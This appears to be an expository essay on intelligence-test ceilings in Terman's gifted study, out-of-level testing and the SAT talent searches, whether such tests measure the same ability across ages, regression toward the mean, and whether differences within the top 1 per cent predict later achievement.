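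Terman attributed the drop at ages 12 and 13 mainly to the fact that many of the brightest children of that age were already in high school and so outside the search. This must be partly true, since able children often skipped grades. But the ceiling would have produced a drop even if none of them had left for high school. The highest corrected mental age was 258 months, which is 170 per cent of an age of about 12 years 8 months. No older child could reach a corrected IQ of 170, which rules out roughly two-thirds of the 12- and 13-year-old age range.

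More than twenty years later, Terman still thought the older children's scores were too low. He and Oden wrote that in a good many cases the correction was not enough to show a child's true standing.

### The high school pupils

Terman turned to a written test, the Terman Group Test, for high school pupils. The principals of 95 Californian high schools helped with the survey. The qualifying score rose with age, from 135 points for pupils under 12 to 195 points for those 15 or older. By 1925 this part of the study had 378 members. The results disappointed Terman at first because he could not control the testing conditions as he had in the main search.

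The group test that the high school pupils took also had a ceiling. Terman and Oden converted the scores of 428 pupils to IQs and corrected them for the test's "inadequate top", but the average was still only 142.6 (standard deviation 4.8). The 1,070 children in the study who had qualified on the Stanford-Binet averaged 151.0 (standard deviation 10.6). Terman and Oden blamed the difference on the group test and said that follow-up results to 1945 showed the high school pupils to be at least as highly selected as the Stanford-Binet children.

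The follow-up results support that argument better than the lower average does, because the average alone proves little unless one knows which test to trust. On a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15, people above a cut-off of 135 have an average of about 140 and a standard deviation of about 5. The high school pupils come close to both figures. The Stanford-Binet group has far too many very high scores to fit such a curve, so its average may be too high rather than the high school group's too low.

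### Testing the group as adults

The 1916 scale could no longer measure the children once they grew up. Terman's formula treated every adult as 16 years old, or 192 months, and the highest mental age on the scale was 234 months, so the highest possible adult IQ was 234 / 192 × 100, or 122. Every member of the group would have scored below the standard for admission.

Terman built the Concept Mastery Test for the adult follow-ups. Test-takers identify pairs of words as synonyms or opposites and solve analogies. He wanted it to be hard enough to distinguish between very able adults, so that he could compare their ability with their later achievements.

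Word questions suit this purpose because a language has many rare words and difficult distinctions, so a test writer can keep adding harder questions. But a test made of vocabulary and analogies is narrower than the Stanford-Binet, whose adult groups also included paper cutting, a code and repeating seven digits backwards. It also favours people who read widely. If someone's rank within Terman's group changed between childhood and adulthood, the difference in content could explain part of the change.

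### The two future Nobel laureates

Critics of the study often mention that it rejected, as children, William Shockley, who shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in physics for work on the transistor, and Luis Alvarez, who won the physics prize in 1968. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) report in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists* that Terman's team screened both boys and that their IQ scores were too low.

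The ceiling of the Stanford-Binet is a poor explanation for why Alvarez and Shockley missed the cut. Alvarez was about ten when he took the test, according to Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think*. The scale went up to 195 at that age, so a score below 140 was more than 55 points below the ceiling. Shockley, who was born in February 1910, was 11 or 12 during the search. The highest possible IQ at 12 was 163, and a boy of that age who passed all the lower tests needed to pass five or six of the twelve adult tests to reach the standard of 137. Shockley had less room than Alvarez, but he would still have had to fail about half of the hardest tests to miss the cut.

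Warne and colleagues simulated Terman's selection from 168,000 candidates to find out why he missed future Nobel laureates. Their model accounted for the reliability of IQ scores and the relationship between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. In the simulations, Terman was unlikely to select future laureates, mostly because so few people win the prize and his IQ cutoff was so high.

As a rough calculation, suppose a child who met Terman's standard was twenty times as likely as any other child to win a Nobel Prize. Only 649 of the 168,000 pupils qualified, so they would still account for about 7 per cent of future winners. With two future winners among the pupils, the chance that at least one qualified would be about 14 per cent. Terman could therefore have missed both even with a test strongly related to later eminence.

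Measurement error makes selection less certain for children near the cutoff. If the reliability of a score is 0.90, its standard error is 4.7 points, and a child whose true level is 145 will score below 140 about one time in seven. Harder questions wouldn't have removed this error for a ten-year-old, because the scale already had plenty of questions above his level.

Warne and colleagues conclude that the changes Terman would have needed to identify one or both boys were impractical. On a normal curve, for example, an IQ cutoff of 125 would admit about 1 pupil in 21, or about 8,000 of the 168,000.

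## Out-of-level testing, from Hollingworth to the SAT talent searches

When a test had no questions hard enough for a child, Terman added months to the child's score. Other psychologists looked for harder questions, which were easiest to find in tests for older people. *History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted* (Warne, 2012) defines out-of-level testing as giving a gifted child a test designed for and normed on an older population. Most writers on gifted education call it above-level testing. The best-known example is 12-year-olds taking the SAT, which talent searches organise for thousands of children at a time.

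### What the term includes

Out-of-level testing and adaptive testing both try to match the questions to the child. In out-of-level testing, an adult picks the test beforehand, and the child gets the same test as the older people who take it. In adaptive testing, a computer picks the questions as the child answers. According to Imagine Schools, a US school network, before tests were given on computers each grade had its own booklet, which suited about 90 to 95 per cent of the pupils, and an advanced pupil needed a booklet from one or two grades higher. An adaptive test removes this need if it includes questions from those higher grades. The one in Hujar's study did, so it combined the two methods.

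Acceleration means moving a child through school faster, for instance by skipping a grade or taking mathematics with older pupils. Out-of-level tests can help in deciding whether to accelerate a child, and Shoplik (2016), in *The Best-Kept Secret in Gifted Education*, lists this among their main uses. But a child can take the test without being accelerated.

In US school assessment, the term has also meant giving a pupil who is far behind a test from a lower grade. The reasoning about measurement is the same. *Be Fair With Achievement Testing* argues that a score has little value when a pupil has answered only a third or less of the questions correctly, because guesses may account for much of it. On a 40-question test with four choices per question, a pupil who guesses every answer will get 13 or more right about 18 per cent of the time. The objections are different, because an easier test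 can hide the fact that nobody has taught the pupil the material for their grade, whereas a gifted child who takes a harder test has already done well on the ordinary one.

### Child E

In November 1916 Leta Hollingworth, a new instructor at Teachers College, Columbia University, was teaching a class on mentally deficient children and wanted to show her students a bright child for contrast. Two schoolteachers suggested a boy of 8 years 4 months, whom she later called Child E. She gave him the newly published Stanford-Binet in front of about thirty students. The test took two sittings of about fifty minutes.

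E passed every test up to year XII. His credits above that level correspond to four of the six tests for year XIV, three of the six average adult tests and two of the six superior adult tests. He defined 64 of the 100 vocabulary words, one fewer than the average adult standard required. He defined a harpy as "a kind of half-bird, half-woman, referred to in Virgil". His mental age was 15 years 7 months (187 months) and his actual age was 100 months, so his ratio IQ was 187.

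Hollingworth (1942), in *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet*, wrote that the child E had exhausted the scale and that his IQ was therefore "at least" 187. He had exhausted it only in the sense that he was still passing some of the hardest tests and might have passed a few harder ones. He failed nine of the last 18 tests, and the highest possible IQ at his age was 234. Terman's later correction would have added three months to his mental age and raised his IQ to 190.

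Another of her cases, Child C, is a much clearer example of a ceiling. At 9 years 10 months he had a mental age of 18 years 6 months and an IQ of 188. Two years later his mental age was the same, which would have given him an IQ of 156. Hollingworth recorded that the test no longer measured him. He still had room to improve on the Army Alpha, a written test that the US Army had used for recruits in the First World War. He scored 146 out of 212 at the age of 9, 195 at 12 and 210 at 19.

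Hansen (1992), in *Discovering highly gifted students*, credits Hollingworth with introducing out-of-level testing when she tested E in 1916. But the Stanford-Binet was a scale for all ages, and any examiner following Terman's instructions would have continued into the adult tests. E's test in the spring of 1920 was a clearer example of out-of-level testing. He was about 12 and applying to Columbia College, where he took the Thorndike Mental Tests for Freshmen and came second out of 483 entrants, whose median age was about 18. This result was more useful to the college than his IQ because it compared him with his future classmates.

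The following year, when E was 13, Hollingworth gave him two forms of the Army Alpha, a test for adult recruits. He scored 194 and 201. The test was already becoming too easy for him, as he finished some parts without error in about two-thirds of the time allowed, and the scoring gave no extra credit for finishing early.

### Joseph Bates and the first talent search

Out-of-level testing became a large-scale method about fifty years later, through the work of Julian Stanley, a specialist in test theory at Johns Hopkins University. *A quiet revolution* (Stanley, 2005) describes how it started. In the summer of 1968 a computer science professor, Doris Lidtke, told Stanley about Joseph Bates, a 12-year-old who was the outstanding student in a computing programme at Johns Hopkins. Stanley, who had chaired the College Board's committee of examiners for its aptitude tests, decided to give Bates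 the SAT. Many people, including Stanley, thought this was rash for a boy of 13, but Bates was already taking some college courses, so Stanley reasoned that he could also cope with a college-level test.

Bates's scores were well within the range for new students at selective colleges. Stanley then looked for a high school that would let Bates take mainly 11th- and 12th-grade courses, but the principals he approached thought the idea ridiculous. Bates therefore enrolled full-time at Johns Hopkins. He had bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science by age 17. A second 13-year-old, Jonathan, followed him and also did well.

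Two successes are weak evidence for a test, especially when both boys had already shown that they could handle college work. Stanley recognised that he couldn't generalise from Bates alone. In 1971 he used a five-year grant of $266,100 from the Spencer Foundation to set up the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which held its first talent search in March 1972, with 450 entrants. The search also tested knowledge of science, but some children who knew a lot of science did not reason especially well in mathematics. After that, SMPY gave the science test only to those who had scored well in mathematics.

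Using the SAT also made the search cheaper to run, because a whole room could take the test at once, whereas Terman had needed a trained examiner to sit with each child. The SAT was a difficult multiple-choice test, and its publisher kept the questions secret. At first SMPY gave and marked the mathematical part, SAT-M, itself. From about 1980 the children took both parts at the ordinary national sessions, and a new organisation at Johns Hopkins, now the Center for Talented Youth (CTY), ran the search. Duke, Northwestern and Denver universities soon started their own searches, and the four together covered the whole country. The Johns Hopkins search alone had about 85,000 entrants in 2004.

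### From the 97th percentile to the SAT

The first of a talent search's two stages uses scores that children already have from their school's achievement tests. Every September, CTY notified the schools in its region and encouraged them to tell eligible pupils about the search (Barnett, 2005). According to Hansen, a pupil usually needed to be at or above the 97th percentile for their grade, though some searches accepted the 95th. Since the grade-level test can't rank the pupils at the top, a search for the most able pupils has to admit everyone who scores near the test's limit.

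In the second stage these children take the SAT, typically in grade 7, when they are 12 or 13. Hansen gives the results for pupils who were all at the 99th percentile on their grade-level tests, from earlier work by Joyce VanTassel-Baska:

| SAT score | Share of pupils, SAT-M | Share of pupils, SAT-V |
|---|---|---|
| 200–300 | 2% | 6% |
| 310–400 | 21% | 39% |
| 410–500 | 40% | 40% |
| 510–600 | 29% | 13% |
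| 610–700 | 6% | 2% |
| 710–800 | 1% | 1% |

Three seventh-graders whose school reports all put them at the 99th percentile in mathematics might score 290, 470 and 720 on the SAT-M. Within this group of high scorers, the first child is in the bottom 2 per cent, the second is near the middle and the third is in the top 1 per cent. With a margin of error of about 30 points either way, the child with 470 might well get 500 on another day, but luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between 470 and 720. Duke TIP's fact sheet *Above-Level Testing is an Important Tool for Assessing the Educational Needs* makes the same point with three pupils of its own, but they are only an illustration, and it gives no data on how common such differences are.

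VanTassel-Baska suggested honours classes, enrichment seminars and university summer courses for pupils with scores of up to about 520, and college-level courses, skipping grades and early entrance to college for those above about 500. The overlap between the two ranges is sensible given the margin of error.

The SAT is probably too hard to measure the child with 290 well, because the lowest possible score is 200. Hansen recommends retesting until a child's score is within two standard deviations of the test's average. For a moderately gifted child, she suggests a test for pupils only one or two years older.

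SMPY chose the children for its long-term study with a series of rising cut-offs:

| Years of search | SAT-M at least | or SAT-V at least | Estimated rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–74 | 390 | 370 | 1 in 100 |
| 1976–79 | 500 | 430 | 1 in 200 |
| 1980–83 | 700 | 630 | 1 in 10,000 |

The children in the last group had to reach 700 or 630 before they turned 13. On a normal curve, 1 in 10,000 corresponds to an IQ of about 156.

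Hansen's table gives a rough check on the highest cut-off. About 1 per cent of the pupils in the top 1 per cent of their grade scored above 700 on the SAT-M, which works out to 1 in 10,000 and matches the rarity given for that cut-off. The match is partly luck, because the table's figure is rounded and could stand for anything from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 20,000. The pupils who chose to take the SAT may also have been more able than others at the 99th percentile, which would make such scores even rarer.

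A child needed to reach only one of the two cut-offs. If 1 child in 10,000 reaches each cut-off and few reach both, nearly 2 in 10,000 qualify. The rule admits children whose abilities are uneven, like those of E, who could not put together a single object in a mechanical construction test. Assouline, in *Professor Marcia Gentry Walked the Talk*, contrasts this approach with school gifted programmes, which often select the top 3 to 5 per cent on a single overall IQ score. Such a programme can easily miss a child with exceptional ability in mathematics and ordinary ability elsewhere.

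### Five reasons to test out of level

Warne found that writers often give five reasons for out-of-level testing: it raises the ceiling, spreads out the scores so that they distinguish better between children, makes the scores more reliable, supports sound interpretations, and reduces regression toward the mean. He concluded that all five have theoretical support but that the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

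The evidence is strongest that out-of-level testing raises the ceiling. Only about 1 per cent of the pupils in Hansen's table scored above 700 on either part of the SAT, so nearly all of them had room to score higher. But even the SAT's ceiling is too low for a very few children. Hansen mentions Adrian Seng, an Australian boy who scored 760 on the SAT-M, 40 points below the maximum, at the age of 8 years 10 months. He was about four years younger than most of the children in the talent searches.

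A wide spread of scores is less convincing on its own, because random guessing would also produce a spread. The spread has to be much larger than the measurement error. The standard deviation of the SAT-M scores in Hansen's table is about 95 points. If the standard error is 30 points, error accounts for (30 / 95)², or about 10 per cent, of the variance. The reliability within this group is then about 0.90, even though the children's grade-level percentiles were all the same.

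Grade-level tests are much less reliable for such a group than their published figures suggest. If a test has a reliability of 0.95 for a whole grade, and scores follow a normal curve with no ceiling, the correlation between first and second scores would be only about 0.69 among pupils who scored in the top 1 per cent the first time, because they differ so little from one another. A ceiling would lower it further. This comparison is weakest in its use of the SAT's 30-point error, which College Board estimated for much older students. A 12-year-old who hasn't studied the material may guess more often, which would make the error larger.

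Whether the scores can be interpreted soundly is less settled. Hansen argues that teachers take a score of 700 seriously because they know what it means for a college applicant, and Adrian's school responded to his 760 by letting him skip grades and work ahead in individual subjects. But teachers could find a score persuasive even if it meant something different for a child. Warne, Doty and colleagues (2016) noted in *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups* that little research had examined how individual questions work for younger test-takers. In their data, most questions worked similarly in both age groups, and some of the exceptions seemed to depend on what pupils had studied.

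People with extreme scores tend to score closer to average when they take a test again, because extreme scores are partly luck. This effect, called regression toward the mean, matters for any programme that admits children on one high score. An out-of-level test reduces it by measuring more precisely at the top, but some remains. With a group average of about 474 and a reliability of 0.90, a child who scores 720 on the SAT-M would be expected to get about 474 + 0.90 × 246, or 695, on an immediate second attempt. That child met the 700 cut-off the first time but would be slightly more likely than not to miss it the second time.

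### Talent searches in 2025 and 2026

The talent searches are still running, but there are fewer of them and they rely less on the SAT. Duke closed its programme in the early 2020s. In *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* (2025), Lupkowski-Shoplik, Hinshaw and colleagues describe the method as well established after fifty years. They want schools to adopt it so that pupils get harder work all year instead of only in short courses outside school. Shoplik complained in 2016 that few schools used it.

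Children can now take out-of-level tests much younger. Prometric, which administers CTY's tests, lists the School and College Ability Test for pupils from grade 2 and a spatial reasoning test from grade 5. The first covers verbal and quantitative reasoning. CTY Greece's *Exams* describes Greek and English versions of both tests, which Johns Hopkins develops and scores. Northwestern's Center for Talent Development provides a remote out-of-level test for children in grades 3 to 5 who want to join the programmes of the Davidson Institute, a US non-profit for very able children.

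Older children can still use college admission tests. The Institute for Educational Advancement's *Testing Requirements* for a scholarship aimed at students who were in grade 7 in 2025–26 includes the SAT and allows the ACT, a rival admission test, in place of Northwestern's test.

Some children now qualify for the Johns Hopkins Center for Talented Youth (CTY) without an out-of-level test. *Submitting existing test scores for CTY eligibility*, a CTY help page from 2023, states that the center accepts scores at the 98th percentile on a range of tests that children may already have taken at school. This saves families time and money, but it omits the out-of-level test that made the talent search useful. A 98th-percentile score on a grade-level test doesn't show whether a child would have scored 300 or 700 on the SAT. CTY does have a higher level of eligibility. TestPrep-Online's *Johns Hopkins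 Center for Talented Youth (CTY) Programs*, a commercial guide, describes the ordinary level as readiness for work two grades ahead and the advanced level as readiness for work four grades ahead.

In 2024 College Board replaced the paper SAT in the United States with a shorter digital version, which has 98 questions instead of 154. The second half of each section now adapts to the first, so a child who starts badly spends less time guessing at questions that are far too hard. But that child also can't reach the highest scores, so an able 12-year-old who starts poorly on unfamiliar material can't make up for it later, as a child could on the paper test.

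SMPY's old cut-offs don't carry over to today's SAT. In 1995 the College Board reset the SAT's scale, which raised an average verbal score by about 75 points, so a 630 in reading and writing is now much less rare than a 630 on the SAT-V was in 1983. A programme that wants to identify the top 1 in 10,000 would have to work out new cut-offs from recent scores.

Cost and access keep some children out of the talent searches. SAT registration costs $68, and College Board's fee waivers are for low-income students in grades 11 and 12, so a 12-year-old from a poor family has to rely on help from the talent search or a school. The family also has to hear about the search in the first place. Assouline asks whether some groups are under-represented because of the tests themselves or because of who gets to take them and how schools use the results.

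Assouline suggests that school districts consider universal screening, assessing every pupil and using several kinds of information. In the Santa Barbara check in Terman's study, teachers had overlooked about a quarter of the qualifying children, which supports the idea. Screening everyone at grade level would bring more children to the second stage of a talent search, but someone would still have to pay for the harder test.

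## Whether an older group's test measures the same thing in a child

If a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old both score 700 on the SAT-M, we can conclude that they are equally good at mathematics only if the test is hard enough for the 12-year-old and its questions draw on the same ability at both ages. The talent searches showed that the SAT-M is hard enough, since few children in the top 1 per cent of their grade came near its maximum.

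The scoring method can separate such children further. *Differentiating Among High-Achieving Learners* (LeBeau, Assouline and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of scoring an above-level test in mathematics, reading and science taken by 1,893 high-achieving pupils in grades 4 to 6. The choice between classical scoring, which counts correct answers, and item response theory could change who seems ready for advanced work. But comparing scoring methods can't show that a question works the same way for a ten-year-old as for the older pupils it was meant for.

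It is harder to establish whether the ability is the same at both ages. Stanley thought it was not quite the same, and he saw this as an advantage.

### Solving algebra problems without algebra

The College Board designed the SAT-M for students who had taken some algebra and geometry. Most seventh-graders in the talent searches had not yet learned first-year algebra. Stanley and his colleague Camilla Benbow argued that these children had to reason their way to answers that older students reached with a method they already knew.

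Lola Minor and Benbow set out the argument in a chapter of *Intellectual Talent* (1996), edited by Benbow and Lubinski, using the levels of thinking that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom described. High school students mostly work at the level of application, using a known method on a new problem. Seventh-graders work one level higher, at analysis, taking a problem apart and finding how the parts are related.

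Suppose a shop sells pens for $3 and notebooks for $5, and someone buys 20 items for $76. A 17-year-old writes two equations and solves them. A 12-year-old who has never seen an equation might reason that 20 pens would cost $60, and that the extra $16 must come from notebooks, which cost $2 more than pens, so there are eight notebooks. The older student has shown that they learned the algebra they were taught, while the younger one has worked out a method without being taught one.

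This makes the test look like a purer measure of reasoning in children, but it weakens the case for comparing scores across ages, because a 700 may reflect mostly reasoning in a 12-year-old and a good deal of schooling in a 17-year-old.

A child may also score high at 12 because of early lessons or practice on SAT questions. In the SAT-M that Minor and Benbow analysed, 17 of the 59 questions were algebra. Suppose a child with no algebra guesses and gets three right, while an equally able child with a tutor gets ten. The difference of seven is larger than the average gap of about six questions between the seventh-graders and the high school students who took that test. Duke TIP, which ran its own talent search, recommended above-level tests partly to assess what pupils "have already learned", which is close to this interpretation.

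Which explanation is correct affects what the child should do next. Cognitively Speaking (2005), a newsletter from the publisher of a reasoning test, argues that reasoning becomes more important when the content of a subject changes abruptly, as in the move from arithmetic to algebra. Many 12-year-olds are about to make that move. A child who reasoned out the answers is probably better prepared for it than one who memorised how to do a certain type of question. The publisher has an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible.

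### Equal ability and equal expected scores

Psychologists have a general condition for comparing scores between groups. A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability get equal scores on average, whichever group they belong to. (The same condition applies to any scale that is supposed to cover both people and AI systems.)

The condition can fail for a single question. Differential item functioning means that a question is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. Suppose an algebra question has a difficulty of 1 on the Rasch scale for students who have had algebra and 2 for those who haven't. A student with an ability of 2 has a 73 per cent chance of answering it correctly if they have had algebra and a 50 per cent chance if they haven't. A lower success rate in one group doesn't by itself show differential item functioning, because that group may be less able.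 Researchers therefore compare people with the same total score, or check whether the gap between the groups on a question is unusually large or small for that test.

Both checks miss bias that affects every question equally. If a lack of schooling made every question harder for 12-year-olds by the same amount, those with an ability of 3 would do as well as 17-year-olds with an ability of 2 on every question. No question would stand out, and the test would underestimate all the children equally. A researcher can find this kind of bias only with evidence from outside the test.

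### One SAT, two age groups

In another chapter of the same book, Benbow and Wolins compared the answers of 8,879 seventh-graders and about 7,350 high school students who took the SAT-M in January 1981. The seventh-graders had scored at or above the 97th percentile on a grade-level test. The high school students were mostly planning to go to college but had not been screened by test score.

On a typical question, about 51 per cent of the high school boys and 42 per cent of the girls chose the right answer, compared with 40 per cent of the seventh-grade boys and 33 per cent of the girls. The questions' order of difficulty was nearly the same in both age groups, with a correlation of 0.95. Benbow and Wolins concluded that the test measured both groups with comparable precision.

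A correlation of 0.95 allows larger differences on individual questions than it seems to, because the questions varied so much in difficulty that any two groups would find roughly the same ones hard. The reported correlation and spread imply that if half of the high school students got a question right, typically between 32 and 49 per cent of seventh-graders would. Benbow and Wolins also estimated that age in general accounted for almost the same amount of variation in results (0.028) as particular questions being unusually hard or easy for one age group (0.025). For sex, the variation from particular questions was less than a fifth of the general difference. They were mainly concerned with bias between boys and girls, and their conclusion that the questions were fair is much better supported for sex than for age.

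Nine of the 59 questions were easier for the seventh-graders. These seemed to require abstract reasoning more than advanced knowledge, as Stanley's claim would predict, although Benbow and Wolins did not fully analyze the content. The children may also have had more recent practice. About half of the nine questions were among those with the largest gaps between boys and girls, a group that included a simple percentage and a comparison of two fractions. Seventh-graders have probably studied both topics more recently than high school students.

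### Does the score have the same structure?

Minor and Benbow used the same answers to examine how scores on different kinds of question are related. They sorted the questions into arithmetic, algebra, geometry and miscellaneous, then divided these groups into 15 small sets. They used factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why people who do well on one set tend to do well on another. A set's loading on an ability shows how strongly its score depends on that ability.

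They tested increasingly strict versions of the idea that the SAT-M measures the same thing at both ages. The loosest version requires only that the same sets depend on the same abilities, and it fitted very well, with a typical error of 0.012 in each age group. When they also required the loadings to be equal in both groups, the error rose to 0.095 for the high school students and 0.090 for the seventh-graders. When they compared boys with girls of the same age, the same requirement produced errors of only 0.035 to 0.048. They described the two age groups as "structurally, but not quantitatively, similar" and advised against interpreting a seventh-grader's score the same way as a high school student's.

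The difference between the ages is modest. The version with equal loadings scored 0.977 on an index of fit where values above 0.9 usually count as good, and the loosest version scored 0.992.

The cause of the difference is also unclear. The seventh-graders' loadings were lower in every area, but least so in arithmetic. The high school students' published average loadings were about 0.70 for arithmetic, 0.69 for algebra and 0.72 for geometry, while the seventh-graders' were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.49. Minor and Benbow took this as support for Stanley's view, since the children seemed to use arithmetic to solve problems that older students solved with specialised knowledge. But children who had learned little besides arithmetic would produce the same pattern, whether or not they reasoned especially well. Difficulty could also produce it, because arithmetic questions were the easiest and geometry questions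 the hardest, and a question so hard that most children guess reveals little about their ability.

The three abilities also correlated more strongly with one another in the high school students (0.91 to 0.97) than in the seventh-graders (0.84 to 0.92). Minor and Benbow saw this as a sign that mathematical skills become more integrated with age, though the seventh-graders' narrower range of ability may explain part of the difference. Similarly, Breit and co-workers found that the results of 1,848 pupils became more even across school subjects between grades 5 and 7, especially among high achievers.

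Minor and Benbow's analysis used information on how scores vary together but not on their average level, so even a perfect fit would not have shown that a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old of equal ability get the same score.

### Children and older students of similar ability

Warne and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. One of their studies found that question difficulties on the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills correlated highly between gifted middle school pupils and the older pupils the tests were meant for. This evidence has the same weakness as the 0.95 from 1981. The other study compared middle and high school students with similar scores on a separate intelligence test, the Reynolds Intellectual Assessment Scales. The high school students answered SAT-M questions faster and were more familiar with the content.

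This suggests that schooling gives older students an advantage that has little to do with general ability, particularly on a timed test. But scores on tests like the Reynolds scales are normally relative to age, so a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old with the same score may not be equally able, and some of the older students' speed may come from greater ability.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. A college that admits a 13-year-old because of a 700 needs the score to mean roughly what it means for other applicants. If the child reached it with less knowledge and more reasoning, the child may have gaps to fill. A talent search that only ranks 12-year-olds doesn't need the comparison with high school students, but it needs the test to work the same way for children with different schooling, and some questions may not. A programme can reduce this problem by asking what mathematics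 each child has studied, and by judging a 600 from a child with no algebra differently from a 600 from a child with two years of it.

### Growing faster and ending higher

Even a perfectly fair test at age 12 measures only how far a child has developed by then. A child who is ahead may be heading for a higher adult level, or may just be reaching an ordinary adult level sooner, much as a boy who is tall at 12 may have grown early and end up at average height.

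Suppose Anna and Ben both score 60 at age 12, on a scale where a score means the same thing at every age. Anna has reached 80 per cent of her adult level, and Ben has reached 60 per cent of his.

| | Age 12 | Age 14 | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 (80%) | 67.5 (90%) | 75 |
| Ben | 60 (60%) | 75 (75%) | 100 |

No test at age 12 can distinguish the two children, however many hard questions it has. A second test at 14 would help, but if each score has a standard error of 3, the standard error of the difference between the children's scores is about 4.2. Their gap of 7.5 points at 14 could still be due to chance, and it would take several tests over several years to be fairly sure that it isn't.

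Fox (1981), in *Identification of the Academically Gifted*, described Stanley's method as equating precocity, or being ahead of one's age, with academic talent. This is reasonable for choosing next year's mathematics class, because Anna and Ben are ready for the same work now. It is a bigger assumption when the goal is to find future mathematicians, which is one reason SMPY followed its members into adulthood.

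### Why top scores don't last

Lohman and Korb (2006), in *Gifted Today but not Tomorrow*, report that most children who score in the top few percentiles in one grade stay there for no more than a year or two. Part of the reason is regression toward the mean, which affects every group selected for a high score unless the first and second scores correlate perfectly.

The table shows the size of the effect for children in the top 3 per cent, the usual entry level for a talent search. It assumes both sets of scores follow a normal curve. On an IQ scale, these children average about 134 on the first test.

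| Correlation between the two tests | Still in the top 3 per cent | Average second score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 61% | 131 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 127 |
| 0.7 | 35% | 124 |

A correlation of 0.8 is high for psychology, yet more than half of the children lose their place. Most of them don't fall far, since the group's average is still well above 120.

Broader groups are more stable. At the same correlation of 0.8, about 56 per cent of the top 10 per cent would stay there. The share was similar in a study of American pupils from grade 3 to grade 8. According to the National Education Policy Center, nearly three in five of those at or above the 90th percentile in grade 3 stayed at that level, and the vast majority of the others stayed above the 70th. These figures alone don't show that schools failed the pupils who dropped out of the top group.

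Lohman and Korb give four causes of regression: errors of measurement, differences in how fast children grow, changes in what the test covers from one level to the next, and changes in the norm group. A harder test reduces measurement error for able children, but it can't correct for the other three causes. Anna, for example, would lose ground to Ben even if both took error-free tests.

Regression is stronger when the first test comes early. *Developmental Changes in High Cognitive Ability Children* (Blanch, Escorial and Colom, 2025) followed 1,580 British twins who had scored above 115 at age 7. Their average fell from 118 at age 7 to 115 at 12, 112 at 16 and 108 at 21. A drop from 18 points above 100 to 8 is what one would expect if the correlation between scores at 7 and 21 was a little over 0.4. The children took different tests at different ages, so some of the fall may be due to changes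 in content.

A score at 12 should predict later ability better than one from earlier childhood. Tucker-Drob and Briley (2014), in *Continuity of Genetic and Environmental Influences on Cognition Across the Life Span*, combined results from long-term studies of twins and adopted children and found that people's rank order in cognitive ability becomes much more stable with age. Blanch and colleagues give the correlations from that paper as about 0.3 in early life, 0.6 at age 10 and 0.7 at 16. With a correlation of 0.65, children who are three standard deviations above average at 12 would later average about two above. That is the top 2 or 3 per cent, compared with 1 in 740 for the original score.

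Some people also become high scorers later. In the twin study, the 388 people who scored above 120 at age 21 had a wide range of earlier scores. Education Week (2011) reported that most American pupils who became high achievers after grade 3 had started between the 50th and 80th percentiles. Talent searches usually require a score at the 97th percentile, so a search that tested children only once would have missed most of these pupils.

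## Whether differences within the top 1 per cent predict later achievement

Out-of-level tests separate children who all score at the 99th percentile on school tests. These differences are useful only if they correspond to something outside the test, such as what the children go on to do. A score's predictive validity is how well it predicts a later outcome. Some psychologists have doubted that scores this high predict anything.

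### The threshold claim

According to the threshold claim, ability matters for achievement only up to some level. Benbow and Lubinski (1993), in *Psychological profiles of the mathematically talented*, name MacKinnon, Renzulli and Wallach among those who thought being in the top 1 per cent in mathematics was enough for exceptional work in science. Many writers put the threshold lower. In 2005 a group of scientists wrote to the journal *Science* that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers.

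Among people selected for high ability, interests, persistence and luck nearly always explain more of who succeeds than ability does, because they vary a great deal within the group and ability varies little. Benbow and Lubinski accept this, and point out that the most important attribute in a highly selective field often varies least among the people in it. Their results conflict only with the stronger claim that extra ability makes no difference at all.

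The best-known support for the stronger form of the claim came from Terman's study. From about 730 gifted men, Terman and Oden compared the 150 they judged most successful with the 150 they judged least successful. The two groups' average childhood IQs differed by only a few points. The successful men stood out more for persistence, self-confidence and favourable family backgrounds. Many readers concluded that IQ stops mattering at around 140.

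People also cite Terman's rejection of Shockley, but Shockley was below the cut-off, so his career is not evidence of whether children with IQs of 170 later achieve more than children with IQs of 140. Nature (2016) gives his IQ as 129 and reports that Terman's group produced only a few esteemed scientists.

### Why Terman's comparison proves little

Suppose there is no threshold, and ability correlates 0.5 with success across the whole population. Within the top 1 per cent the correlation would be only about 0.18, because these people differ so little in ability. The most and least successful fifths would differ in ability by about half the group's standard deviation. IQs among the children who qualified on the Stanford-Binet had a standard deviation of 10.6, so the expected gap is about five points. The small difference that Terman and Oden found is therefore roughly what we'd expect if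 extra ability kept helping at every level.

A ceiling would make the measured gap even smaller. If half the men had reached the maximum score, a true gap of five points would be measured as about 2.5. If 84 per cent had reached it, the measured gap would be less than one point, and a researcher could easily report that the successful and unsuccessful men had been equally able as children.

The ceiling was probably a minor problem for most of Terman's main group, since 543 of the 643 children were under 12 and the scale still had room above their scores. It mattered more for the older children. At 13½, the entry standard was only 12 points below the highest possible uncorrected IQ, so the uncorrected scores of those who later succeeded and those who did not all had to fall within that range. The high school pupils had taken a different test, which also had a low ceiling.

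The SAT gives a clearer example, because students who are well below its ceiling at 13 can reach it a few years later. In Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007), David Lubinski, who directs SMPY with Camilla Benbow, explains that the ablest students all score near the top when they take the SAT in high school, though their scores at 13 are far apart. A researcher who had only the high school scores would be unlikely to find a link between ability and later success in this group.

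Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, say that a fair study of the threshold claim needs a test hard enough to separate people within the top 1 per cent, a large sample, several rare outcomes, and enough years for careers to develop. The outcomes have to be rare because an outcome can have a ceiling too. If nearly everyone in a group finishes college, a degree can't distinguish its most able members from the rest.

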